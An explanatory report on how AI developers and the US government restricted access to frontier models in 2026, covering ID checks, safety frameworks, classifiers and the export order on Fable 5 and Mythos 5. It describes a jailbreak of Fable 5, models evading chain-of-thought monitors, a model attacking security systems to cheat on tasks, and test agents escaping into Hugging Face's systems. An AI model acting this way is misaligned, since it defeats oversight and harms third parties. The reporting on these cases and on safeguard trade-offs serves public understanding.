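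Anthropic's plans for how widely to use the identity checks are less clear. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that Anthropic spokesperson Michael Aciman described them as part of an appeals process for a small group of users whose accounts had been flagged but not banned. A later version of Anthropic's help page describes broader use. Anthropic may ask users to verify their identity when they try to use "certain capabilities", during routine checks, or for other safety and compliance reasons. Organisations may have to provide their legal name, address and registration number. The page also says Anthropic uses the data only to confirm identity and meet its legal and safety obligations. Those obligations could presumably include a future order to check nationality.

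Even then, the documents would often be inadequate. Most US states do not show citizenship on a driving licence, and foreigners living there on a visa can get one, as Gizmodo points out. A passport is better evidence, but a foreign passport does not prove that its holder lacks American citizenship, because some people are dual citizens. It also does not show whether the holder has a green card, which would exempt them from an ordinary deemed-export rule.

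The new privacy clause also leaves out most business use, because it applies only to consumer accounts and not to Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans or its developer platform, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. The commercial terms require business customers to cooperate with reasonable requests to verify their identity, but the customer is usually an organisation. For example, a Filipino nurse at a Boston hospital might type a request into scheduling software that the hospital buys from a company that uses Claude. Anthropic has a contract with the software company, which has one with the hospital, and only the hospital is likely to have seen the nurse's passport. To exclude foreigners reliably, Anthropic would need both organisations to check individual users and keep the results up to date.

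Many users objected to the checks Anthropic introduced. Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* noted that the policy did not explain what would trigger a request, and described a hostile discussion on Reddit. Some users distrusted Persona because, Gizmodo reported, researchers had earlier found the company comparing users' biometric data with government watchlists. Anthropic says that Persona may use Claude users' data only for verification and fraud prevention, and that Anthropic does not train its models on it. Persona, not Anthropic, stores the ID images and selfies, though Anthropic can view them when it reviews an appeal. This limits the number of copies, but users still have to trust both companies with information they cannot change after a leak, such as the shape of their face.

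Nationality checks could also lead to discrimination at work. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find out whether foreign employees and contractors could reach the two suspended models, directly or through other software. An employer following such a restriction might have to give a foreign engineer a weaker model than an American colleague in the same job, or might start to prefer American applicants. US law generally forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, and often by citizenship, in hiring and firing, unless another law requires it. An employer therefore risks breaking an export order if it checks too little, and could face a discrimination claim if it excludes more people than the order requires.

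## Why do developers hold back their own strongest models?

A customer who passes every check on location and ownership may still not get a developer's strongest model. Anthropic and OpenAI reserve some abilities, mainly in cybersecurity and biology, for vetted users. In 2026, both companies also delayed training and releases. Their test results support the safety reasons they give, but each company judges its own models by its own rules and can also benefit commercially from holding them back.

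### From a test result to a release decision

Under the companies' safety frameworks, a developer can still release a model that crosses a danger threshold, but it must first add safeguards. It then judges whether the safeguards are good enough and decides whether to release the model, release a restricted version, or wait.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model rated "High" could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model rated "Critical" could create new ways of causing severe harm, so OpenAI also needs safeguards during development.

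Google DeepMind has a similar policy, as TIME's *Inside Anthropic* noted. In its Frontier Safety Framework, the company calls the thresholds Critical Capability Levels and links them to measures for protecting a model's weights and preventing misuse.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is less binding than it used to be. Under the May 2025 version, the company could deploy a model only if its abilities were well short of the next threshold or the required safeguards were in place. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. One threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. For these models, Anthropic plans to keep protections at least as strong as its current ones. It recommends that every developer also make a strong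 argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

Anthropic expects to meet that standard, but says of its industry recommendations as a whole that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The concern is reasonable, but the public is left with a weaker promise, because Anthropic can now fall short of its own recommendations without breaking its policy. It can also do more than the policy requires, and in April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks fit.

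Some thresholds are hard to test for. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research doubles the pace of progress. No single test score can show whether either condition is met. In February, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of this threshold, but conceded that its assessments were "more subjective than we would like".

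### Releasing a model rated "Critical"

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is an example of this process. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says a model reaches the Critical threshold in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI decided that Astra might meet this definition, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It continued testing the model but paused any work on it that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

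Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in its training data, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it also built an attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a file. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold.

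OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra two days later, after judging that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk. It first gave access to approved organisations in Daybreak, its trusted-access programme for cybersecurity. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT users and developers would get access within days. The widely available version will review code for security problems but refuse to write code that exploits them, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better*. OpenAI initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that officials had reviewed the model under a voluntary White House process and requested no changes to its safeguards.

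OpenAI's evidence for these safeguards is mixed. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but about one in twelve still got past its refusals, which is why OpenAI adds classifiers and monitoring. In another test, OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs and Astra in none.

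However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. Astra is less likely to reveal misbehaviour in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, and can sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers tell it to carry out sabotage. If a model can hide what it is doing, its good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence that it is safe.

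OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November with the same Critical rating for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's safety documentation, quoted by the AI blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it was also the first model OpenAI had released to outside users with a High rating for AI self-improvement. OpenAI found that the model resisted jailbreaks less well in some respects, and changed which high-risk requests it would refuse. The model was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. OpenAI said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet, but thezvi doubts that chain-of-thought monitoring will remain useful for long.

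### Small groups and separate versions

The most restrictive release gives a model only to a small group of partners. In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to its partners in Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had a similar tool.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards. Having two versions let Anthropic sell the model for ordinary programming and other uses without also giving every customer its ability to break into computers.

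OpenAI's Daybreak has two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved organisations OpenAI's general models for defensive work, such as analysing malware and checking that fixes work. Daybreak Red offers models specially trained to find flaws and show how an attacker could exploit them, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*. In November, OpenAI gave some Red customers GPT-6 Cyber, which it also rates Critical. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reported that OpenAI's researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classed as high severity. Mozilla has begun releasing fixes, the kind of head start these programmes are meant to give defenders.

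Biology raises the same problem, because a vaccine researcher and someone making a weapon may ask similar questions about a virus. Anthropic's policy lets the company exempt trusted users from some classifiers. When it planned this system in 2024, Anthropic said it would consider whether an applicant was trustworthy and whether the proposed use was beneficial.

### Classifiers and the safety margin

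For everyone else, the main barrier is the safeguard classifier. Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers block clearly harmful tasks, such as combining several flaws into an attack. They also block ambiguous tasks, such as searching a program for weaknesses, which both attackers and defenders do.

Anthropic then adds a "safety margin" by deliberately blocking some requests that are probably harmless. Suppose a programmer asks why a payroll program crashes when someone enters a very long name. The question is almost certainly innocent, but the same fault might let an attacker take control of the program, so a classifier with a wide margin may block the request.

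The margin also makes jailbreaks less useful. Somebody who gets slightly past the classifier will usually reach only the harmless requests in the margin, and would need a much broader jailbreak to reach the dangerous ones.

A wide margin can block many harmless requests for each extra attack it stops, because harmless requests far outnumber attacks. In a hypothetical case where a classifier checks a million requests, 100 of them from attackers, widening the margin might reduce missed attacks from ten to two but block another 20,000 harmless requests. That would be 2,500 extra refusals for each additional attack stopped. Anthropic faced this kind of choice with Fable 5 and made the margin much larger than for any earlier model.

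Anthropic then tightened the safeguards again after Amazon researchers found a way around them. It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, but acknowledged that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. When the classifier blocks a Fable user's request, the user gets an answer from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and a notice of the switch.

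OpenAI's safeguards can also interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks that seem unrelated to cybersecurity. If its monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue. A task running through the API stops, which is a bigger problem for a business that leaves an agent working overnight.

Defenders may lose the most. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI has paused work on its Astra AI model* quotes Alex Goller of the security company Illumio as saying that the staff dealing with the attack could not use frontier models. Goller thought that Daybreak Blue would fix this problem. It can do so only for organisations that OpenAI has approved in advance, and OpenAI concedes that its limits on Astra will still prevent some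 defensive work, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported.

### Usage caps

Some limits on new models have little to do with safety. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, subscribers to several Claude plans could spend up to half of their weekly usage allowance on it. After 7 July they had to buy usage credits to use it. The cap rationed an expensive product, whether because Anthropic was short of compute or wanted more revenue. It did not keep a dangerous ability from anyone, since the safeguards were the same for people who paid extra.

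A usage cap set for safety would depend on the risk, and paying more would not remove it. OpenAI sets a similar limit on the types of request Astra accepts, making it refuse a wider range of cybersecurity requests from accounts the company considers high-risk. OpenAI also released Astra to Daybreak organisations a few days before ordinary subscribers. It is harder to tell whether this delay was for safety, because a gradual launch gives a company time to notice misuse but also spreads out the demand for computing power.

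### Delays

In the summer of 2022, before it had a safety framework, Anthropic chose not to release its first Claude chatbot and kept testing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later. TIME judged that Anthropic's decision probably cost it billions of dollars, and the race that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had hoped to avoid began anyway.

In February 2025, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei postponed the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet after the company's safety staff warned that it might help people make biological weapons. After almost a week of tests, they decided that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which drew on reporting by Bloomberg.

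The delays in 2026 also affected training. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. A month later it halted the rollout of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirms that the company held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

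On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers for detecting misuse improve. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that the company was using the delay in training to move technical staff to safety work and set up computers that would better protect model weights from theft.

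The third step is a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model for research into making later models more capable. Meanwhile, it can still use the model for safety and security research. The wait is meant to slow a cycle in which each AI system helps build a stronger successor. METR, a nonprofit that studies AI capabilities, had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to help from AI.

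Amodei said no particular incident prompted the training delay and that Anthropic would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He called the six-week delay "substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

### Safety, profit, compute or publicity?

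The best evidence that the companies are worried about safety is that they have made sacrifices for it. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring its models during training and testing used about 20% as much computing power as running the models. It also published unflattering results about how well Astra could evade those monitors. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead.

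A shortage of compute cannot explain the most important restriction, the one on Mythos 5. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model, so answering a question should take about the same amount of compute with either. A company that was only short of chips would have had little reason to sell Fable 5 widely and restrict Mythos 5. A shortage is harder to rule out for Mythos Preview, because Anthropic was not selling a public version in April.

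Commercial motives are harder to separate from safety, because a reputation for caution is valuable. Amodei says that many people have joined Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Those companies then often become more interested in the practice. He sees this as a way to raise industry standards, but it also means that caution helps Anthropic compete for staff and sometimes for customers.

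Other critics think the companies exaggerate the danger for political advantage. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to obtain regulations that would favour it. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) disagreed and thought the company's leaders were sincere. But people can sincerely believe in a rule that also benefits them, so the leaders' sincerity does not settle the matter.

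The charge of publicity-seeking is strongest for the November delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can check when training starts. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its share prospectus on 26 October, so the news was partly old when Amodei announced it 11 days after the company's stock market debut. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, before the debut.

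The prospectus is also evidence in Anthropic's favour, because it warned investors that safety measures could slow the company's progress and reduce its revenue, and misleading investors carries a legal risk. Even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did move the date. The 15.9% rise in Anthropic's shares on the day of the announcement does not show that investors welcomed the delay, because MSCI was adding the company to its global stock indexes at the close of trading, and funds that follow those indexes had to buy the shares regardless.

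Some critics say the companies restrain themselves too little. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define its fourth level of safety protections by the time a model needed the third. When Claude Opus 4 reached that point in May 2025, the company had set out which abilities would require the fourth level, but not the detailed tests for early warning signs that it had promised. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the original commitment. This is accurate, but it also shows that a company can easily change a voluntary promise before it becomes inconvenient.

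Outside inspectors could make such promises easier to trust. Anthropic let METR's researchers examine internal data and interview its staff, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have promised some evaluators access similar to an employee's. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi writes that the companies have not fully delivered this access, partly because they want to protect their trade secrets.

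## What happened when Washington closed two models to foreigners?

In June 2026, a gap in one of Anthropic's voluntary safeguards led the Commerce Department to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by law. Anthropic switched both models off on 12 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Officials and the company still disagree about how dangerous the gap was and whether Anthropic refused to close it.

### Distrust before the order

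Anthropic had already fallen out with the Pentagon. The department wanted a contract that let it use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. When the talks failed, the administration told federal agencies to stop using the models, and in March the Pentagon designated the company a "supply-chain risk". The label bars the military from using Anthropic's models and defence contractors from using them in Pentagon work. No American business had received it before, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Anthropic sued on 9 March in a federal court in northern California. In September the Pentagon said it had stopped using the company's products.

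Relations with the rest of the government improved in April, when Anthropic consulted national security agencies about who should get Mythos Preview. Anthropic first gave access to 12 American companies, then to about 40 more. Later it submitted a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them abroad, and the administration approved it. Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 others. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China, according to Washington Post reporting cited by Herrera and Nolan.

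Anthropic cut the company off. The White House says it had threatened export controls over the matter, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), but a source close to Anthropic says Anthropic acted without any such threat. The additions damaged the security agencies' trust in Anthropic. The National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

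### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit one.

Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak that day, but added that he worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's frontier models. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

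The administration asked the NSA to review Amazon's findings and decided the evidence was sufficient, Digital Today reported. About six senior officials then took part in three calls with Anthropic. Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow and not a serious threat. Bessent told him he was making the wrong decision.

At 1 pm on Friday 12 June, the government phoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, an Anthropic source told Axios. The Commerce Department's order, a letter from Secretary Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm and took effect immediately. Users had lost access by about 10 pm. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, later said the 90-minute deadline was part of the order, but by the source's account the deadline had passed at 2:30 pm, almost three hours before the order arrived.

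### How an order about foreigners shut out Americans

Lutnick's letter required a licence before Anthropic could export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reprints the passage from a Bloomberg report. Lutnick also explained how to apply for a licence, so formally this was not a complete ban.

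The letter's wording differs slightly from Anthropic's description of an order against "any foreign national". The export regulations exclude US green card holders from the term "foreign person", but "any destination worldwide" appears to cover Americans abroad. Read literally, the letter would have let a French citizen with a green card use Fable 5 in Chicago but barred an American from using it in Lisbon.

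Anthropic's routine checks could not sort its users this way. Anthropic might have kept the models running for a few American companies that could vouch for every employee, but it had no list of such companies, and Fable 5 had been on general sale for only three days. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, many of whom needed the models for their work. A mistake could bring what Lutnick called "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

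The government may have wanted the shutdown all along. *How the world's top AI models were revived* (Axios, 2026) reports that, according to a US official, Amodei phoned Lutnick that night after realising that the order meant taking the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. That account fits the earlier phone call, in which the government had demanded the removal of both models, not the exclusion of foreigners. Export law gave Commerce no obvious way to stop a company selling software to Americans, but the order had that effect because Anthropic could not apply it to foreigners alone.

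### A voluntary safeguard becomes a public matter

Anthropic put cybersecurity safeguards on Fable 5, though no law required it to, because it considered the underlying model too dangerous for general release. Officials could then use this reasoning to argue that if the model was safe to sell only because of the safeguards, a way around them meant that the public had a dangerous model.

Lutnick gave a different reason in the letter, which was that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. This connected the order to the export laws he was relying on. He described no evidence that such users had obtained them and mentioned no specific flaw. Anthropic had to infer from its conversations with officials that the jailbreak was the cause.

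The jailbreak also does not explain why the order included Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to get around and was available only to a small number of trusted partners. The quarrel over Anthropic's access list is a better explanation. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter, who said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson said officials never raised Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak and the order.

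### Conflicting accounts

As Axios, Dawn, Albergotti and Herrera and Nolan reported them, the claims of the two sides conflict on several points:

| Question | Administration officials and advisers | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the government accept Fable 5's release? | Anthropic knew a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway | Officials helped test Fable 5 and approved its release |
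| How much warning did Anthropic get? | Officials spent hours trying to persuade the company to act | The government gave no warning before Friday and no details of the threat |
| Did Anthropic refuse to act? | Amodei dismissed the jailbreak and refused to fix it | The company did not refuse to resolve the issue |
| How serious was the bypass? | It unlocked dangerous hacking abilities | Weaker models could do the same, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak |

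Anthropic's side has given different accounts of the government's approval. A source close to the company first told Axios only that Anthropic had notified officials of the planned release several times and that they had not objected. Within days, the company was saying it had explicit approval. Since no law required approval, an official who raised no objection may not have thought of that as giving consent.

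The accounts of Friday's calls are easier to reconcile. A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Anthropic says officials offered only verbal evidence. Officials may have spent hours pressing the company without showing it much evidence.

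Officials wanted Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. The company later needed more than two weeks to produce a fix that satisfied the government, so withdrawing the models was realistically the only way to meet the 90-minute deadline. Anthropic did not withdraw them until it received the letter. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

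Some of Anthropic's critics blame the order as much on how the company treated the administration as on security. One administration official complained to Axios that colleagues had given Anthropic a second chance and that the company "screwed us". A source familiar with the administration's thinking said a change of attitude might be enough if nobody could make the models impossible to jailbreak. These remarks make it harder to believe that the decision rested on technical evidence alone.

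The evidence does not show that Washington closed the models as revenge for the Pentagon dispute. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, and a White House official both denied any connection. Bessent, who took Jassy's warning, had earlier helped repair relations with Anthropic. The Commerce Department also had an agreement with Anthropic to test its models before release, even while the Pentagon was treating the company as a security risk.

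### What the technical evidence shows

Anthropic published the most detailed evidence on 30 June. It found that several less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Every model it tested, even its own smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one piece of code that exploited a flaw. A company source said developers already knew about the vulnerabilities and had patched them (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*).

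Anthropic ran these tests itself. Its first statement, on 12 June, described Amazon's technique as a way of finding minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic mentioned the exploit code only in its later account.

Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the model questions that defenders normally ask, and she thought the government's response was far out of proportion to the findings.

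Moussouris also signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised the letter, which had more than 40 signatories on the evening of Sunday 14 June (Axios, *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026) and nearly 150 two days later (Axios, *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). The signatories argued that other leading models had the same weakness and that withdrawing Anthropic's models would hurt defenders more than attackers. The point about defenders is stronger for Mythos 5, because Fable 5's classifiers already blocked a good deal of defensive work. Stamos also thought the precedent would discourage American developers from letting their models do security research.

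Officials could accept all of Anthropic's test results and still defend the order. One told Axios that the administration did not regard other models as national security threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. On this view, it matters little that Haiku could reproduce Amazon's example, because the danger is that somebody might use a similar bypass to reach abilities Haiku does not have.

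This is the disagreement Hoefer described between capability-based and incremental-risk approaches. Anthropic judged the bypass by what it added to tools already available, while officials looked at how capable the model behind the safeguard was. The most useful evidence would be a test of whether Amazon's technique, or a variation on it, could unlock the model's most dangerous capabilities. Anthropic says the technique unlocked none of these. The government says it ran its own tests but has not published the results.

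The public knows only secondhand what CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, concluded about Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". A US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA had rejected Anthropic's initial changes as not good enough. Both statements could be true, since safeguards can be stronger than anyone else's and still fall short of what officials want, but outsiders cannot check either one. Earlier in June, administration officials had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*.

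### How access returned

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June and met officials at the Commerce Department the next day. Tom Brown, a co-founder with technical expertise, became one of the company's main negotiators. Herrera and Nolan reported that the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday, but the two sides were soon working on a deal again.

Some early reports that the models had returned were wrong. On 18 June an Anthropic executive in Seoul said he was confident that they would be available "in the coming days", but Herrera and Nolan found both still offline that evening. The next day, Trump told Axios that Anthropic was no longer a national security threat. Tech Jacks Solutions covered the remark and described the models as "reportedly restored with nationality controls". Anthropic had no permission to restore either model to foreigners until 26 June, and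 it never restored Fable 5 with nationality checks.

Mythos 5, the less restricted of the two models, came back first. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of organisations from the licence requirement, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. The list included more than 100 US institutions, among them large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick could change the list "at any time".

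This arrangement avoided the problem of checking nationality, because officials approved an organisation and its staff could then use the model whatever passport they held. It would not have worked for Fable 5, which Anthropic sold to the general public, and the restrictions on that model stayed in place. A Canadian programmer whose employer was approved could now legally use Mythos 5 but not the more heavily safeguarded Fable 5.

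On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. He wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (CNA, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*), although no law required the model to be approved. The government was still worried about such systems. On the same day, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced AI models to nuclear weapons (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

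Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days, while Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations. The export controls no longer applied, so Anthropic could again decide who used Mythos 5, but it said it was still coordinating with the government on when other partners, including foreign ones, could have the model. Officials could still bring the controls back.

### The terms

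The main technical change was the new classifier aimed at Amazon's technique. Anthropic said that in the few cases where the technique still works, the answers are not detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier addresses only this known bypass, so other jailbreaks may still work.

Lutnick's letter also recorded Anthropic's promises to look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on procedures for releasing later models, and report malicious activity. Thomas and colleagues reported that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose a licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

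Anthropic said that, under the arrangement, it will give chosen government agencies early access to new models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security. The agencies will also get access to the models' safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release. Anthropic also said it will tell officials about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and let them test the fixes. It will send them its threat reports before publication and provide staff and computing power for joint research.

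Anthropic called some of these commitments an extension of work it was already doing, but they have more force than its earlier promises. If it breaks its promises to Lutnick, it could lose the right to offer a model to foreigners, and in practice to anybody, whereas it mostly risks criticism when it falls short of its own safety policy.

The terms did not settle how bad a jailbreak has to be before the government should act. Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Its proposal scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on what it adds to existing tools, since weaker models could do the same work. It might score higher on ease of discovery, because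 it was relatively simple. Companies and officials could therefore agree on all four scores and still disagree about the response if they weigh the scores differently.

### The government's explanation to Congress

On 18 June, while the models were still offline, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives asked Lutnick to explain the order. They asked whether the worrying ability was unique to Anthropic's models, which tests the department had relied on, when it had first warned the company, and what would persuade the department to lift the restriction (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They wanted answers by 26 June and offered to discuss classified material in private.

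Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, gave some answers on 14 July at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing on his agency's budget. *FY27 BIS Budget*, his prepared statement (Kessler, 2026), did not mention Anthropic, so the subject came up only when members asked.

Kessler would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns with the White House, but he said the order "wasn't based on a phone call," according to S&P Global (2026). He said the government had acted on its own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether BIS had done that evaluation, he pointed to CAISI.

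Kessler's answer is consistent with Jassy's call having started the process and a government evaluation then deciding the outcome. But he did not say whether the evaluation concerned Amazon's bypass or Mythos-class models in general. If it concerned the bypass, officials had only about a day between the call and the letter to complete it. If it concerned Mythos-class models in general, the government could have objected before Anthropic put Fable 5 on sale.

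Kessler also confirmed that the order had not gone through an interagency review. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy help review ordinary licence applications, but he said BIS did not need their formal agreement to send an is-informed letter. This helps explain how Commerce could act so quickly on an order that affected every user of the two models.

Members of both parties were uneasy about how BIS makes policy. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the administration was increasingly making policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before giving it more money for enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". But he said "I think that's going to happen" when asked whether the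 administration would establish public, industry-wide rules for evaluating frontier models, according to Swift (2026), in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*.

Ami Bera, another Democrat, asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate with a voluntary system for reviewing models. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not cooperate.

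## Can export law reach a model that never leaves the country?

No court has decided whether a company exports a hosted model by letting a foreigner use it. From 2009 BIS advised that remote use of computing power or software was generally not an export, but in a June 2026 order the Commerce Department treated it as one. Several lawyers who have analysed the order doubt that the department had the power to do this, though the law makes such orders hard to challenge.

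An export control applies only when somebody sends a commodity, software or technology covered by the regulations abroad or releases it to a foreigner. With a hosted model, the weights stay on the server and the user receives only an answer.

### What is the exported item?

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) writes that the item controlled under export law could be the model's weights, access to the running model, or the model's answers.

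Export law applies most clearly to a model's weights. Copying them to a server in Toronto would be an ordinary export, and giving them to a Canadian researcher in San Francisco would probably be a deemed export. But customers never receive the weights, so a control on the weights alone would restrict Anthropic's foreign staff but not ordinary users. Rozenshtein points out that it could even keep out the researchers needed to fix the problem.

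Access to a model is harder to classify as an export. A deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites BIS's 2016 explanation that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and neither is potential access that reveals nothing about the underlying technology. Someone chatting with Fable 5 does not see its weights, source code or design.

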